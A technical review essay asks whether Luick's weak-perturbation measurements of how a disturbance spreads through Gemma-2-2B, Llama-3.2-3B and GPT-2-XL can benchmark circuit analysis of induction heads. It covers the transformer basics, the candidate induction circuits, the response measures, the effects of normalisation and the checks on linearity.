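# Small-perturbation response measurements as a benchmark for circuit analysis in language models, compared with activation patching

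## What the question is and the concepts it needs

Circuit analysis, a branch of AI interpretability research, tries to find which parts of a language model carry out a given behaviour, such as repeating a phrase that occurred earlier in the text. In *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, Luick (2024) disturbed a model's internal state very slightly at one token and measured how the disturbance spread. The November 2024 abstract proposes that the results from three models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL) "serve as a benchmark for large-scale circuit analysis". Whether they can depends on what a circuit is and on what "benchmark" means, a word that interpretability researchers use in more than one way.

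### The transformer

All three models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. The model keeps one running vector at every token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two sublayers, an attention sublayer and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. A sublayer reads the running vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. If x is the residual stream at the start of a layer, the layer computes:

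x′ = x + Attention(norm(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(norm(x′))

Each sublayer adds to the residual stream x without overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, x equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers, so each sublayer's output stays available to every later one unless a sublayer in between cancels it.

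Attention sublayers move information between positions. Each contains several heads, which independently add their outputs to the residual stream. At every position, a head computes three smaller vectors: a query and a key, which determine where the head reads from, and a value, which determines what it carries over. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at the same position and at each earlier one, then turns the results into weights that sum to one. It averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the position being updated.

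An MLP sublayer works on each position separately. It projects that position's vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. A disturbance at one token can therefore reach a later token only through attention heads.

Normalisation, written "norm" above, brings the vector to a standard scale before it enters a sublayer. For one fixed input, this amounts to an affine map (a matrix multiplication and a shift) with a single rescaling factor. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), follows Elhage and colleagues in merging most of this into the neighbouring weights and leaving normalisation out of the equations. This shortcut needs more care when the vector is perturbed, because the rescaling factor depends on the vector. A large enough perturbation therefore changes the scale of everything else the sublayer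 receives at that position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit compared with the others, the more probable the model makes it as the next token. Many circuit experiments measure the behaviour as the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong answer.

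### Components and circuits

A component is a part of the model on which an experimenter can intervene, such as an attention head or an MLP sublayer. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe the model's whole computation as a directed graph, with components as nodes and flows of information as edges, and a circuit as a subgraph of it.

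Every component reads the same residual stream, so the edges are not separate connections in the model. But because the stream is a sum, an analyst can pick out the term that one earlier head contributed and ask what a later head does with it. In principle, nearly every earlier component has an edge to every later one. A model with 100 components has up to 4,950 such pairs, and real models have more components than that. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that analysts also choose what counts as a node, which may be a whole layer, a sublayer, a head or a single neuron. Two people studying the same behaviour in the same model can therefore produce circuits with different kinds of parts.

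A circuit starts out as a hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers have commonly treated such hypotheses as conclusions, and that it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one.

### Induction and its two-head circuit

Luick studied induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence. Given the tokens A B C D A, a model that does induction predicts B, because B followed A the first time. The rule works for any tokens, including random ones that never occur together in ordinary text.

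Elhage and colleagues worked out how very small transformers do this. Their models had at most two layers and no MLPs. A model with a single layer cannot manage it by this method, since a head there can match tokens only by their own content, and the token that the model has to find (B) looks nothing like the current one (A). What marks out the right B is the token in front of it. With two layers, two heads can divide the work:

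1. A *previous-token head* in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies across which token stood there. After this step the residual stream at the first B also contains the information that A came before.
2. An *induction head* in the second layer computes its keys from the updated vectors. At the second A its query matches the key at the first B, so the head attends there, copies B and raises the logit for B.

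On the sequence A B C D A B C D, with positions numbered from 1 to 8, the second half runs as follows.

| Position | Current token | Where the induction head attends | Predicted next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | position 2: B, preceded by A | B |
| 6 | B | position 3: C, preceded by B | C |
| 7 | C | position 4: D, preceded by C | D |
| 8 | D | position 5: A, preceded by D | A |

In the first half of a repeated sequence, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined had nothing to match, so they attended to a start token and had no effect. The evidence for this account is good in the small models. The heads behaved as described on repeated random sequences, where ordinary word statistics don't help. An analysis of the weights also showed that the keys match identical tokens and the output copies the attended token, as the account requires.

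Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) could not carry out the same weight analysis in models with MLPs, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit. Calling a head in a large model an "induction head" therefore doesn't specify which earlier components feed it.

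The distinction matters because a different wiring can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of one in GPT-2, which they called pointer arithmetic. In this wiring, an earlier head attends from the second A back to the first A and copies its *position*. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one to attend to B. This requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has. GPT-2-XL is one of the three models Luick measured, so the previous-token circuit can't be assumed in advance to explain everything there.

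More recent experiments have found the previous-token step in models with MLPs. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traced induction in language models with 127 million parameters. Removing both previous-token heads lowered one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01. The induction head's query also depended on an MLP and another head in the model's first layer, so the full circuit was larger than a pair of heads.

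The evidence is weaker for models with a billion parameters. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), ablating (knocking out) eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B reduced its accuracy on a synthetic induction test from 4.05% to zero, while ablating a matched random set of heads left it at 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, ablating the previous-token heads reduced accuracy from 1.00% to zero. That drop is weak evidence because accuracy started so low, and the random ablation caused a larger change, raising accuracy to 2.20%.

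None of these figures comes from the models Luick used. Luick wrote in 2024 that the precise circuit for induction "beyond toy models remains elusive". Barez and colleagues still describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex than the two-head circuit, but based on the same core principle.

### Why the field wants standards

Researchers have developed methods for finding circuits faster than ways of judging them. Mueller and colleagues observe that new methods are often compared with older ones through ad hoc evaluations, using metrics that may not generalise. The most common metric, faithfulness, is meant to measure how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour. In their account, it covers two different aims, since some researchers look for components that improve performance on the task, while others look for components with any strong effect on it, including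 harmful ones. Comparing methods on a new task also requires combining several codebases, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026).

The result can be a disagreement that nobody can settle. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right and that their experimental methods had made their findings impossible to compare.

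A shared metric would help only if it ranked circuits correctly, and the usual ones may not. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equally sized circuits from four discovery methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well received the better score on a standard faithfulness metric. This happens because the test replaces the signals outside the circuit, so the components inside it no longer run under their normal conditions.

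Luick's proposal is appealing partly because a weak perturbation leaves the whole model running almost normally, and because the measurement does not require assuming any particular circuit.

### What "benchmark" can mean

One kind of benchmark uses a model built so that its circuit for a task is known in advance. Researchers run a discovery method on the model and check which connections the method got right. Sharkey and colleagues list two ways of making such models: compiling a simple program into a transformer's weights, and forcing a chosen structure on a model during training. The scoring is objective, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes the worry that results on these artificial models may not transfer to naturally trained ones.

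Elsewhere in machine learning, "benchmark" more often means a shared contest with fixed tasks, fixed data, an agreed metric and a public leaderboard. MIB is a contest of this kind for circuit methods, and it also includes a model whose true circuit is known. A contest can rank methods without a known circuit by scoring them on the metric instead. The ranking is then only as reliable as the metric, so the misrankings in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* are a serious problem.

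In the physical sciences, a benchmark can also be a reference measurement. For example, once a laboratory has carefully measured the melting point of a metal, any theory of that metal has to predict the same value. A mismatch counts against the theory, but a wrong theory might still pass this one test.

Luick's text best fits "benchmark" in the sense of a reference measurement. Luick offers a set of results for other circuit analyses to compare with, but no scoring rule or leaderboard. These results cannot serve as an answer key because Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL were trained on ordinary text, and nobody knows their true induction circuits.

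What the proposal has to deliver depends on what "benchmark" means. The proposal would fail immediately as an answer key and would be unfinished as a contest. To serve as a reference measurement, it needs results that other people can reproduce and a way to calculate the response predicted from a proposed circuit. The second requirement may raise the same difficulty as faithfulness scores, because the obvious way to get the prediction is to run the circuit without the rest of the model.

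The measured response must also differ between rival circuits, and for the two induction circuits it might not. Suppose an experimenter disturbs the first A in A B C D A. If the model uses the previous-token circuit, the disturbance passes through B on its way to the second A. With pointer arithmetic, it can go directly from the first A to the second. But a model that uses pointer arithmetic for induction may well have previous-token heads for other purposes, and a response would then appear at B in both cases.

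## Measuring a model's response to a weak perturbation

Luick tested for induction on repeated sequences of random tokens, disturbing one token at a time and recording which later tokens the disturbance reached and at what depth in the model.

### The procedure

1. Draw 64 tokens at random from the model's vocabulary and write them out twice, which gives a sequence of 128 tokens. The length of one copy is T0, so here T0 = 64.
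2. Run the model and record the residual stream at every token position after every sublayer. The index ℓ counts sublayers. The model's input is ℓ = 0, odd values come after attention sublayers and even values after MLPs. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so ℓ goes up to 52.
3. Pick one position i and multiply its vector at ℓ = 0 by (1 − ε), where ε is a small number such as 0.05. Leave all other positions alone.
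4. Run the model again and record the same vectors.
5. At each position j and each ℓ, compare the perturbed vector with the unperturbed one.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every position i.
7. Average the results over all pairs of positions with the same offset, Δj = j − i, and then over 32 random sequences.

Setting ε = 0 leaves the token's vector unchanged, and setting ε = 1 removes it. In these models, a position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so perturbing position i has no effect on the positions before it. Each value of ε requires 128 perturbed runs per sequence, or 4,096 for all 32 sequences. The computation is modest, and Luick ran all the experiments on a single A100 GPU with TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing a model's activations.

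Step 3 has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. The normalisation before each sublayer removes differences of scale:

norm((1 − ε)x) = norm(x)

The first attention sublayer therefore receives almost the same input in both runs. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) derive the general rule that normalisation removes the part of a small disturbance that points along the vector, while the residual stream carries that part forward. The two runs start to differ in direction only after the first attention sublayer adds its output, a, because (1 − ε)x + a is not a multiple of x + a. The first MLP then receives a changed input, and from the second layer onwards attention heads can carry the change to other tokens.

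Normalisation adds a tiny constant to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is not exact and leaves a small remainder. A different perturbation, such as a small push in a random direction, should produce a different response in the first layer.

### Three measures of the response

Let x be the unperturbed vector at some position j and sublayer ℓ, let x′ be the perturbed vector, and let Δ = x′ − x be the difference between them. Luick calculates three quantities:

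- C_Δ = ‖Δ‖, the length (norm) of the difference.
- C_φ = 1 − cos(x′, x), which measures how far the vector has turned. It is zero if the direction has not changed.
- C_ϑ = cos(Δ, x), which gives the direction of the disturbance relative to the original vector. It is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point opposite ways and 0 if they are at right angles.

A two-dimensional example shows how the measures differ.

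| Original vector x | Difference Δ | C_Δ | C_φ | C_ϑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (100, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.00005 | 0 |

C_Δ is the same in all three rows, though the disturbances would affect the next sublayer very differently. Normalisation would remove the second row's disturbance and shrink the third row's about ten times more than the first's. C_φ reflects both effects. Both measures are useful because the residual stream can change in length from layer to layer, and C_Δ may then change only because the overall scale has changed.

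All three measures describe the residual stream, not the logits. A large response at the right token therefore shows that information from the perturbed token has arrived there, but not that this information makes the model more likely to predict the right continuation.

### Reading the offsets

The sequence A B C D A B C D repeats with period T0 = 4. If an experimenter perturbs the first B, at position 2, the effect appears at the second A, at position 5, one token before the second B. This happens because the induction head copies information from the first B to the second A. The effect's offset is therefore 3, or T0 − 1.

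| Perturbed token | Token at offset 3 (T0 − 1) | Prediction made there | Token at offset 4 (T0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, position 2 | A, position 5 | B | B, position 6 |
| C, position 3 | B, position 6 | C | C, position 7 |
| D, position 4 | C, position 7 | D | D, position 8 |
| A, position 5 | D, position 8 | A | none |

A response at offset T0 links a token to its own earlier copy. Some attention heads, called duplicate-token heads, attend to these copies. With Luick's sequences, induction should therefore produce a peak at an offset of 63, and same-token matching should produce one at 64.

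Tests of individual heads use the same arithmetic. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, repeat a random sequence of length L and measure how strongly a head attends from position i to position i − L (its duplicate score) and to position i − L + 1 (its induction score). *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) defines an induction head's target the same way. *What Survives the Reset* classifies a head as an induction head if it gives that target more than 0.3 of its attention on average. These scores measure only one head's attention, while the response measurement combines every route from the perturbed token to the later one, including routes through MLPs and intermediate tokens.

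A peak at T0 is harder to interpret than a peak at T0 − 1 because it combines the effects of different routes. The two-head induction circuit should produce some response at both offsets. A disturbance at the first A changes the key at the first B, so the second A attends to that B slightly more or less than before. This gives a response at T0, the offset from the first A to the second. Pointer arithmetic, the other possible wiring, would also give a response at T0, through its direct route between the two As.

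So induction can contribute to the response at T0 as well as at T0 − 1. An experimenter could separate the two contributions by letting the disturbance reach only an induction head's keys or only its values, but would need to know which head to examine.

### What Luick found

After the last sublayer of Gemma-2-2B, with ε = 0.05, the response had a clear peak at an offset of 63 in both C_Δ and C_φ. The peak rose sharply, then declined more slowly at larger offsets. Luick observed a similar decline after offset 0, the perturbed token itself. The resemblance could be explained by a disturbance reaching a token and then spreading to the tokens after it, though the paper doesn't test that explanation.

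The curve kept the same shape for ε from 0.005 to 0.3. Below about 0.1, doubling ε doubled C_Δ and quadrupled C_φ, as a linear response would. C_Δ was also proportional to ε in GPT-2-XL and Llama-3.2-3B for ε from 0.0005 to 0.05.

In the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, the response peaked at offset 64, the offset for matching tokens. The peak moved to 63 mainly between ℓ ≈ 30 and ℓ ≈ 40, which corresponds to layers 14 to 19 if the first layer is layer 0. C_ϑ changed sign in the same region. The other two models also ended with a peak at 63, but they reached it differently.

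| Model | Layers | Final ℓ | How the peak moves from 64 to 63 | Depth of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 52 | Gradually, mostly at ℓ ≈ 30–40 | 58–77% |
| GPT-2-XL | 48 | 96 | Smoothly, at ℓ ≈ 30–60 | 31–63% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 56 | Moves several times in early layers before settling | No single region |

Luick offers these differences between models as a benchmark for later circuit analyses. Researchers who locate induction heads in these models by other means could compare their results with the depths in the table. For anyone repeating the Llama measurement, the paper is unclear about which model it used. The main text says Llama-3.2-3B, but the list of models gives Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a version with further training to follow instructions.

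Luick also tracked the response at offset 63 through Gemma-2-2B one sublayer at a time. It grew gradually, with noticeable jumps after the attention sublayers of layer 6 (ℓ = 13) and layer 22 (ℓ = 45). C_Δ rose sharply again in the last two layers, mostly because of the MLPs. Over the whole model, attention and MLP sublayers contributed about equally.

One attention jump comes well before the region where the peak moves from 64 to 63, and the other comes after it. These results are compatible because the peak is at whichever offset has the larger response. The response at 63 can jump in layer 6 and still be smaller than the response at 64. The question of where induction emerges therefore has more than one answer in these data.

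Luick scaled each row in the plots of the shift to its own maximum within a narrow range of offsets, so a peak that moves from 64 to 63 could mean that the response at 63 grew or that the response at 64 shrank.

Dividing each row by its maximum also makes the first attention sublayer's response look as strong as any other, though it must be tiny, because normalisation cancels nearly all of the perturbation before it reaches that sublayer. Luick reports a peak in C_Δ at offset 64 there and reasons that same-token matching therefore cannot depend on several layers working together. That conclusion may well be right, since one head can find an earlier copy of a token by itself.

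The late rise in C_Δ may be specific to Gemma-2-2B, or to the norm as a measure, since Luick does not report a matching rise in C_φ. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Jaca and colleagues found that a small disturbance grew in the first few layers, levelled off, and then shrank in the last ones. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) reports growth through every layer except the last in BERT, an older model with bidirectional attention. These experiments used other perturbations and didn't isolate the induction offset, so they don't contradict the Gemma result, but they make it risky to expect late growth in other models.

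After the first layer, the average of C_ϑ stayed between −0.1 and 0.1, so the disturbance was on average nearly at right angles to the original vector. Luick suggests from this that the model encodes induction in an orthogonal subspace, meaning a set of directions separate from those already in use. The evidence for this is weak. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and two unrelated directions in a space that large usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Positive and negative cosines also cancel in an average. Even if every disturbance were at right angles to the vector at its own position, the disturbances at different positions need not share a subspace.

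### What the layer-by-layer increments cannot show

Luick calculated each sublayer's contribution by subtraction:

ΔC(ℓ) = C(ℓ) − C(ℓ − 1)

If the response is 4 before an attention sublayer and 6 after it, that sublayer gets an increment of 2. The increment identifies the layer and the type of sublayer, but not the head. Each attention sublayer in Gemma-2-2B has eight heads, so the jump in layer 6 could come from one or several of them. Two heads in the same sublayer could also respond strongly in opposite directions and leave no visible increment.

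The increments are also unreliable as a measure of how much a sublayer did, because norms do not add. Suppose the disturbance at some token is (4, 0) when it reaches a sublayer. Let u be the difference between the sublayer's outputs in the perturbed and unperturbed runs, and suppose u = (−4, 3), which has a length of 5. The new disturbance is

(4, 0) + (−4, 3) = (0, 3)

with a length of 3. The norm has fallen from 4 to 3, so the sublayer gets an increment of −1, even though it replaced the whole disturbance with a new one. With u = (−8, 0), the disturbance would become (−4, 0). The sublayer would have reversed it completely and received an increment of zero.

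The general formula is

‖Δ + u‖² = ‖Δ‖² + ‖u‖² + 2 Δ·u

Jaca and colleagues give the same expression for the effect of a residual connection on a perturbation. Its last term depends on the angle between the existing perturbation and the sublayer's contribution to it. If that term is negative enough, an active sublayer reduces the perturbation's norm.

Something like this happens in real models. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a steering vector (a vector added to push the model towards a concept) and followed it through the later layers. The part of the disturbance along the injected direction decayed, and the residual stream turned back towards its undisturbed direction. Steering vectors may be much larger than Luick's perturbations, though, and size seems to matter. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) found that LLaMA-2-7B absorbed large disturbances, while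 the effects of small ones accumulated from layer to layer. But the late decline that Jaca and colleagues measured suggests that small disturbances can shrink too.

Another problem with C_φ is that its increments can be negative for a sublayer that doesn't respond to the perturbation. For example, C_φ is about 0.005 when x = (10, 0) and Δ = (0, 1). If a sublayer then adds (10, 0) in both runs, Δ stays the same but x becomes (20, 0), and C_φ drops to about 0.001.

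MLPs cannot move information between tokens, so their increments at offset 63 measure how much they enlarge or reduce a disturbance that attention has already brought there. The roughly equal totals for attention and MLP sublayers therefore don't mean that MLPs do half of the finding and copying of the repeated token.

An analyst can divide the final response into parts that do add by measuring how far each sublayer's change u extends in the direction of the final disturbance. The parts add because, at any token other than the perturbed one, the final disturbance is the sum of the changes from all sublayers. In the first example above, the final disturbance is (0, 3). The existing disturbance, (4, 0), contributes nothing in that direction, and the sublayer contributes 3, which is the whole length. The same method works for single heads, because their outputs also add.

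This measures only direct contributions. An early head may start the whole chain and still get a small share if later heads and MLPs transform its signal. To find out whether the later response depends on that head, an experimenter has to intervene on it.

### Stated limits and later work

Luick lists several limits. The experiments used only repeated random tokens, so they do not show that the method works on real text. They covered the effect of one token on one other token, but the meaning of real text often depends on several tokens together. Three models of similar size are too few to show that the pattern is universal, and larger models may behave differently. The paper also gives no theory of why the response scales so regularly.

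This method would be hard to extend beyond pairs. If the response is exactly proportional to the perturbation, perturbing two tokens together gives the sum of their separate responses. Any joint effect must therefore come from the nonproportional part of the response, which is small when the perturbations are weak. Measuring it would take stronger perturbations or much greater precision.

Luick posted the paper in November 2024. Nobody seems to have replicated it on the same three models since, or used its results as a benchmark for circuit analysis. But other researchers have made similar measurements.

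The closest measurement to Luick's is by Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, which does not cite Luick. They added a small vector to the residual stream of GPT-2-style models at one token after a chosen layer. They then measured the norm of the resulting change at later layers and tokens and averaged it by relative position, much as Luick did. Their prompts were lists of countries and capitals. With a repetitive version of the list, the response rose and fell with the same period as the text.

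This suggests that Luick's offset pattern is not limited to random tokens, although the text was still artificial. The result is weaker as evidence of induction, because same-token matching and induction would both give a pattern with that period. The two differ only in whether the peaks fall on the matching token or one token before it.

The proportional scaling has better independent support. Jaca and colleagues varied the size of their perturbation and fitted a power law to the response in the middle layers. An exponent of 1 would mean exact proportionality, and they obtained 0.993 ± 0.007. For the smallest perturbations, the response stopped shrinking because the 16-bit numbers in the calculation could not represent smaller differences. Anyone repeating Luick's measurement at the low end of its range would need to check for the same limit.

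## Checking that the response is linear, and what linearity proves

In Luick's two scaling laws, C_Δ is proportional to ε and C_φ to ε² for ε below about 0.1. Both laws follow from elementary calculus for any smooth network, so they are a useful check on the measurement but weak evidence about how a model works.

### Deriving the two scaling laws

Take one token position and one sublayer, and treat the residual stream there as a function of ε. If the network is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives

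x(ε) = x + εv + ½ε²w + …

Here v is the rate at which the vector changes as ε moves away from zero, and w describes how that rate itself changes. For small enough ε, the term εv is much larger than the terms after it, so

C_Δ = ‖x(ε) − x‖ ≈ ε‖v‖

For C_φ, split v into a part that points along x and a part v⊥ at right angles to it. To first order, only v⊥ turns the vector, through an angle φ ≈ ε‖v⊥‖/‖x‖. Because 1 − cos φ ≈ φ²/2 for small angles,

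C_φ ≈ ε²‖v⊥‖² / (2‖x‖²)

The square appears because the cosine is flat near zero. It would appear even if the disturbance were far from perpendicular to the original vector, as long as v⊥ is not zero.

The near-orthogonality that Luick reports has a different consequence. If the cosine between v and x is smaller than 0.1 in size, v⊥ accounts for more than 99% of ‖v‖², and the two measures are tied together:

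C_φ ≈ ½ (C_Δ/‖x‖)²

For x = (10, 0) and a disturbance of (0, 1), this gives 0.005, which matches the exact value to three decimal places. The ε² law therefore does not independently confirm linearity. The relationship between the two is only approximate in the real data, because 0.1 is an average and individual token pairs may differ from it.

The derivation requires a smooth network and a nonzero v. Attention weights, normalisation and the activation functions are smooth in all three models, so a copy of Gemma-2-2B with random weights should obey the same laws. The shared exponents of 1 and 2 are therefore not evidence that the three models carry out induction in the same way. The exponents also can't distinguish between proposed circuits, because a wrong circuit made of smooth parts would produce them too. Only the pattern of the response across offsets and layers, or the range of ε over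 which it stays linear, could tell two circuits apart.

Luick left open how such a nonlinear network can behave so regularly. The Taylor expansion explains this for small enough ε, but not why the linear range extends to about 0.1. The width of that range is the empirical finding, and it limits how strongly the response can curve. If C_Δ ≈ ε‖v‖(1 + kε), and the response is within 10% of proportional at ε = 0.1, then k lies between −1 and 1. Luick plots the deviation from proportionality but sets no tolerance, so the exact width is a matter of judgement.

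A response can keep the same shape over offsets, or grow in length in proportion to ε, without being linear. In Gemma-2-2B, the curve over offsets kept its shape up to ε = 0.3, but this only requires the response at every offset to change by the same factor, which need not be proportional to ε. C_Δ measures only the length of the disturbance, which could double each time ε doubles even if the disturbance changes direction. Luick found that C_ϑ, the cosine between the disturbance and the original vector x, settles to a fixed value at small ε. This is consistent with a constant direction but doesn't establish one, because many directions in a 2,304-dimensional space make the same angle with x.

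### What normalisation leaves of the perturbation

Normalisation cancels nearly all of Luick's perturbation before the first attention sublayer, and its formula shows how much remains. Apart from learned weights, the version in Gemma and Llama is

norm(x) = x / √(m + c)

where m is the mean of the squared entries of x, and c is the tiny constant that keeps the cancellation from being exact. Shrinking x by the factor 1 − ε changes m to (1 − ε)²m. To first order in ε, the normalised vector then shrinks by the fraction

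ε · c/(m + c)

GPT-2's version first subtracts the mean of the entries, and the same result holds with their variance in place of m. Typical values of c are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. For c = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 0.05, the remainder depends on the size of the embedding as follows.

| Mean square of the embedding, m | Fractional change in the first attention sublayer's input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 |
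| 0.0001 | 0.0045 |

The cancellation is almost perfect for large embeddings. For very small ones, the remainder is still about one eleventh the size of the original perturbation, so an experimenter has to check m in each model.

Rounding leaves a second remainder. When a computer multiplies a vector by 0.95, it rounds each entry, so the entries don't all shrink by exactly the same proportion. The relative error per entry is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ with 32-bit numbers and at most about 5 × 10⁻⁴ with FP16 (16-bit) numbers.

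These remainders matter for one of Luick's observations, the peak in C_Δ at offset 64 after the first attention sublayer (ℓ = 1) of Gemma-2-2B. At that depth, the disturbance can have reached another token only through this sublayer, so the peak must come from the normaliser's constant or from rounding. The peak can still reflect real attention, because later tokens that attend more to the perturbed token receive more of whatever change remains there. A head that matches identical tokens would produce a peak at 64.

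A sweep of ε would separate the two sources, because the remainder from the constant is proportional to ε and the remainder from rounding hardly depends on it. Luick reports that the scaling at offset 63 holds from ℓ = 1 onwards. This favours the constant as the source, although a value so close to zero is hard to judge in a plot that covers the whole model.

This argument is derived from the formula, not taken from a published finding, and nobody seems to have tested it. A simple test would replace the shrinking with a push of equal length at right angles to x. Normalisation does not cancel such a push, so the response of other tokens at ℓ = 1 should rise, by several orders of magnitude if the embeddings are large.

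The same algebra shows what the later layers respond to. If the first attention sublayer adds a at the perturbed token, the new vector is

(1 − ε)x + a = (1 − ε)(x + a/(1 − ε))

Normalisation removes the overall scale of its input, so shrinking the token embedding by 5% gives the first MLP almost the same input as enlarging the attention output by 5%. The experiment therefore tests a shift in the balance between the token embedding and the attention output. A linear response up to ε = 0.1 is evidence about this shift, but the model may respond differently to other perturbations of the same size.

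### How to run the checks

*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) develops a more exact test for image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector. The test compares the actual change in the output with the change predicted from the network's first derivatives, using two measures. The size ratio is the squared length of the actual change divided by the squared length of the predicted one. The cosine between the two changes detects a response that has the right length but the wrong direction. With a tolerance of 10%, the linear regime ends at the smallest perturbation for which the size ratio leaves the range from 0.9 to 1.11 or the cosine falls below 0.9.

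For a measurement like Luick's, the checks would run as follows:

1. Sweep ε over at least three orders of magnitude, for example from 0.0003 to 0.3, in equal steps on a logarithmic scale.
2. Fit a straight line to log C_Δ against log ε. The slope should be 1, and the slope for C_φ should be 2. Fit individual token pairs as well as averages, because responses that grow too fast and too slowly can cancel in an average.
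3. Calculate v exactly by automatic differentiation, and compare Δ/ε with it in both length and direction.
4. Enlarge the token's vector by ε instead of shrinking it. A linear response reverses exactly, so adding the two responses leaves only the curvature.
5. Repeat the sweep with other perturbations, such as random directions or the difference between two token embeddings.
6. Repeat the smallest perturbations with more precise numbers.

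The fifth step may change the answer most. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested seven trained encoders on 1,000 images, measuring perturbations in gray levels (single steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale). In random directions, the response stopped being linear at a median of between 0.05 and 0.31 gray levels, at most about 0.1% of the brightness range. In the direction to which an encoder was most sensitive, it stopped being linear at even smaller perturbations. For four of the seven encoders, the median was at or below 0.0066 gray levels, the smallest perturbation tested.

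In random directions, the median response first grew faster than predicted and fell short only at larger perturbations, whereas in the most sensitive direction the response fell short from the start. A sweep along one direction therefore can't establish a linear range for the whole model.

Training also shortened the linear range. The median fell from 13.2 gray levels with random weights to 0.12 after training in the ConvNeXt-T encoder, and from 6.9 to 0.16 in a small vision transformer. In ResNet-50, the range was already short with random weights and fell only from 0.26 to 0.15. A similar comparison in language models would show whether Luick's wide range comes from training or was already there before training.

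These results come from image models, and Szymkowiak and colleagues leave open whether other networks have such short linear ranges. Luick's range of 10% looks very wide by comparison. One possible reason is that shrinking a token's vector disturbs the network unusually little, because normalisation removes much of the change.

### The precision floor

Numerical precision limits how small the perturbations in a sweep can be. Above that limit, Jaca and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.993, so with each tenfold increase in the perturbation, the response falls only 1.6% short of a proportional increase. They repeated the layer-by-layer analysis on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini-instruct and got qualitatively the same results.

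The calculations used FP16, in which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, apart. Most activation values lay in that range, and the response levelled off at a floor equal to this spacing. The spacing doubles each time the values double, so the floor should be higher where residual stream entries are larger. The other common 16-bit format, bfloat16, has spacing eight times as wide.

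At ε = 0.0005, the lowest value in Luick's range, an entry of 0.6 should shrink by 0.0003, but in FP16 it can only stay the same or change by about 0.0005. The perturbation would then no longer be a pure rescaling, and normalisation would not remove all of the rounding error. Luick does not state the precision used, but it was probably higher than 16-bit, because C_Δ stayed proportional to ε down to 0.0005 in all three models.

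C_φ reaches its floor sooner because it is proportional to the square of the disturbance. If the disturbance is perpendicular to the vector and 0.0005 times its length, C_φ is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so subtracting the cosine from 1 loses nearly all the precision. It is safer to scale both vectors to length 1 and take half the squared distance between them, which equals 1 − cos φ exactly.

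A floor makes the fitted slope fall towards zero at the smallest perturbations. It can also make relative errors look huge, because both the response and the prediction are close to zero there. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez left these perturbations out of their slope estimates for this reason.

### Small disturbances that grow and larger ones that fade

*Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (June 2026) appears to contradict a wide linear range. The study added random noise to the residual stream of LLaMA-2-7B after a chosen layer, then tracked the relative size of the disturbance, which is its length divided by the length of the undisturbed vector.

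The effect of 1% noise depended on the layer where it was added. Disturbances from early layers mostly grew, while those from middle and late layers shrank as they passed through the rest of the model, and the residual stream turned back towards its undisturbed direction. With 0.01% noise, the disturbance grew with depth wherever it started. The same study covers six other models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. The models compared for absorption had a similar overall pattern across layers, though its strength varied.

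This reversal could not happen in a linear regime, because noise a hundred times larger would cause a disturbance a hundred times larger at every later layer, and the proportion that survives would stay the same. If the reversal is real, the linear range for random noise in LLaMA-2-7B must end below 1%, which is a tenth of the limit Luick found for shrinking a token.

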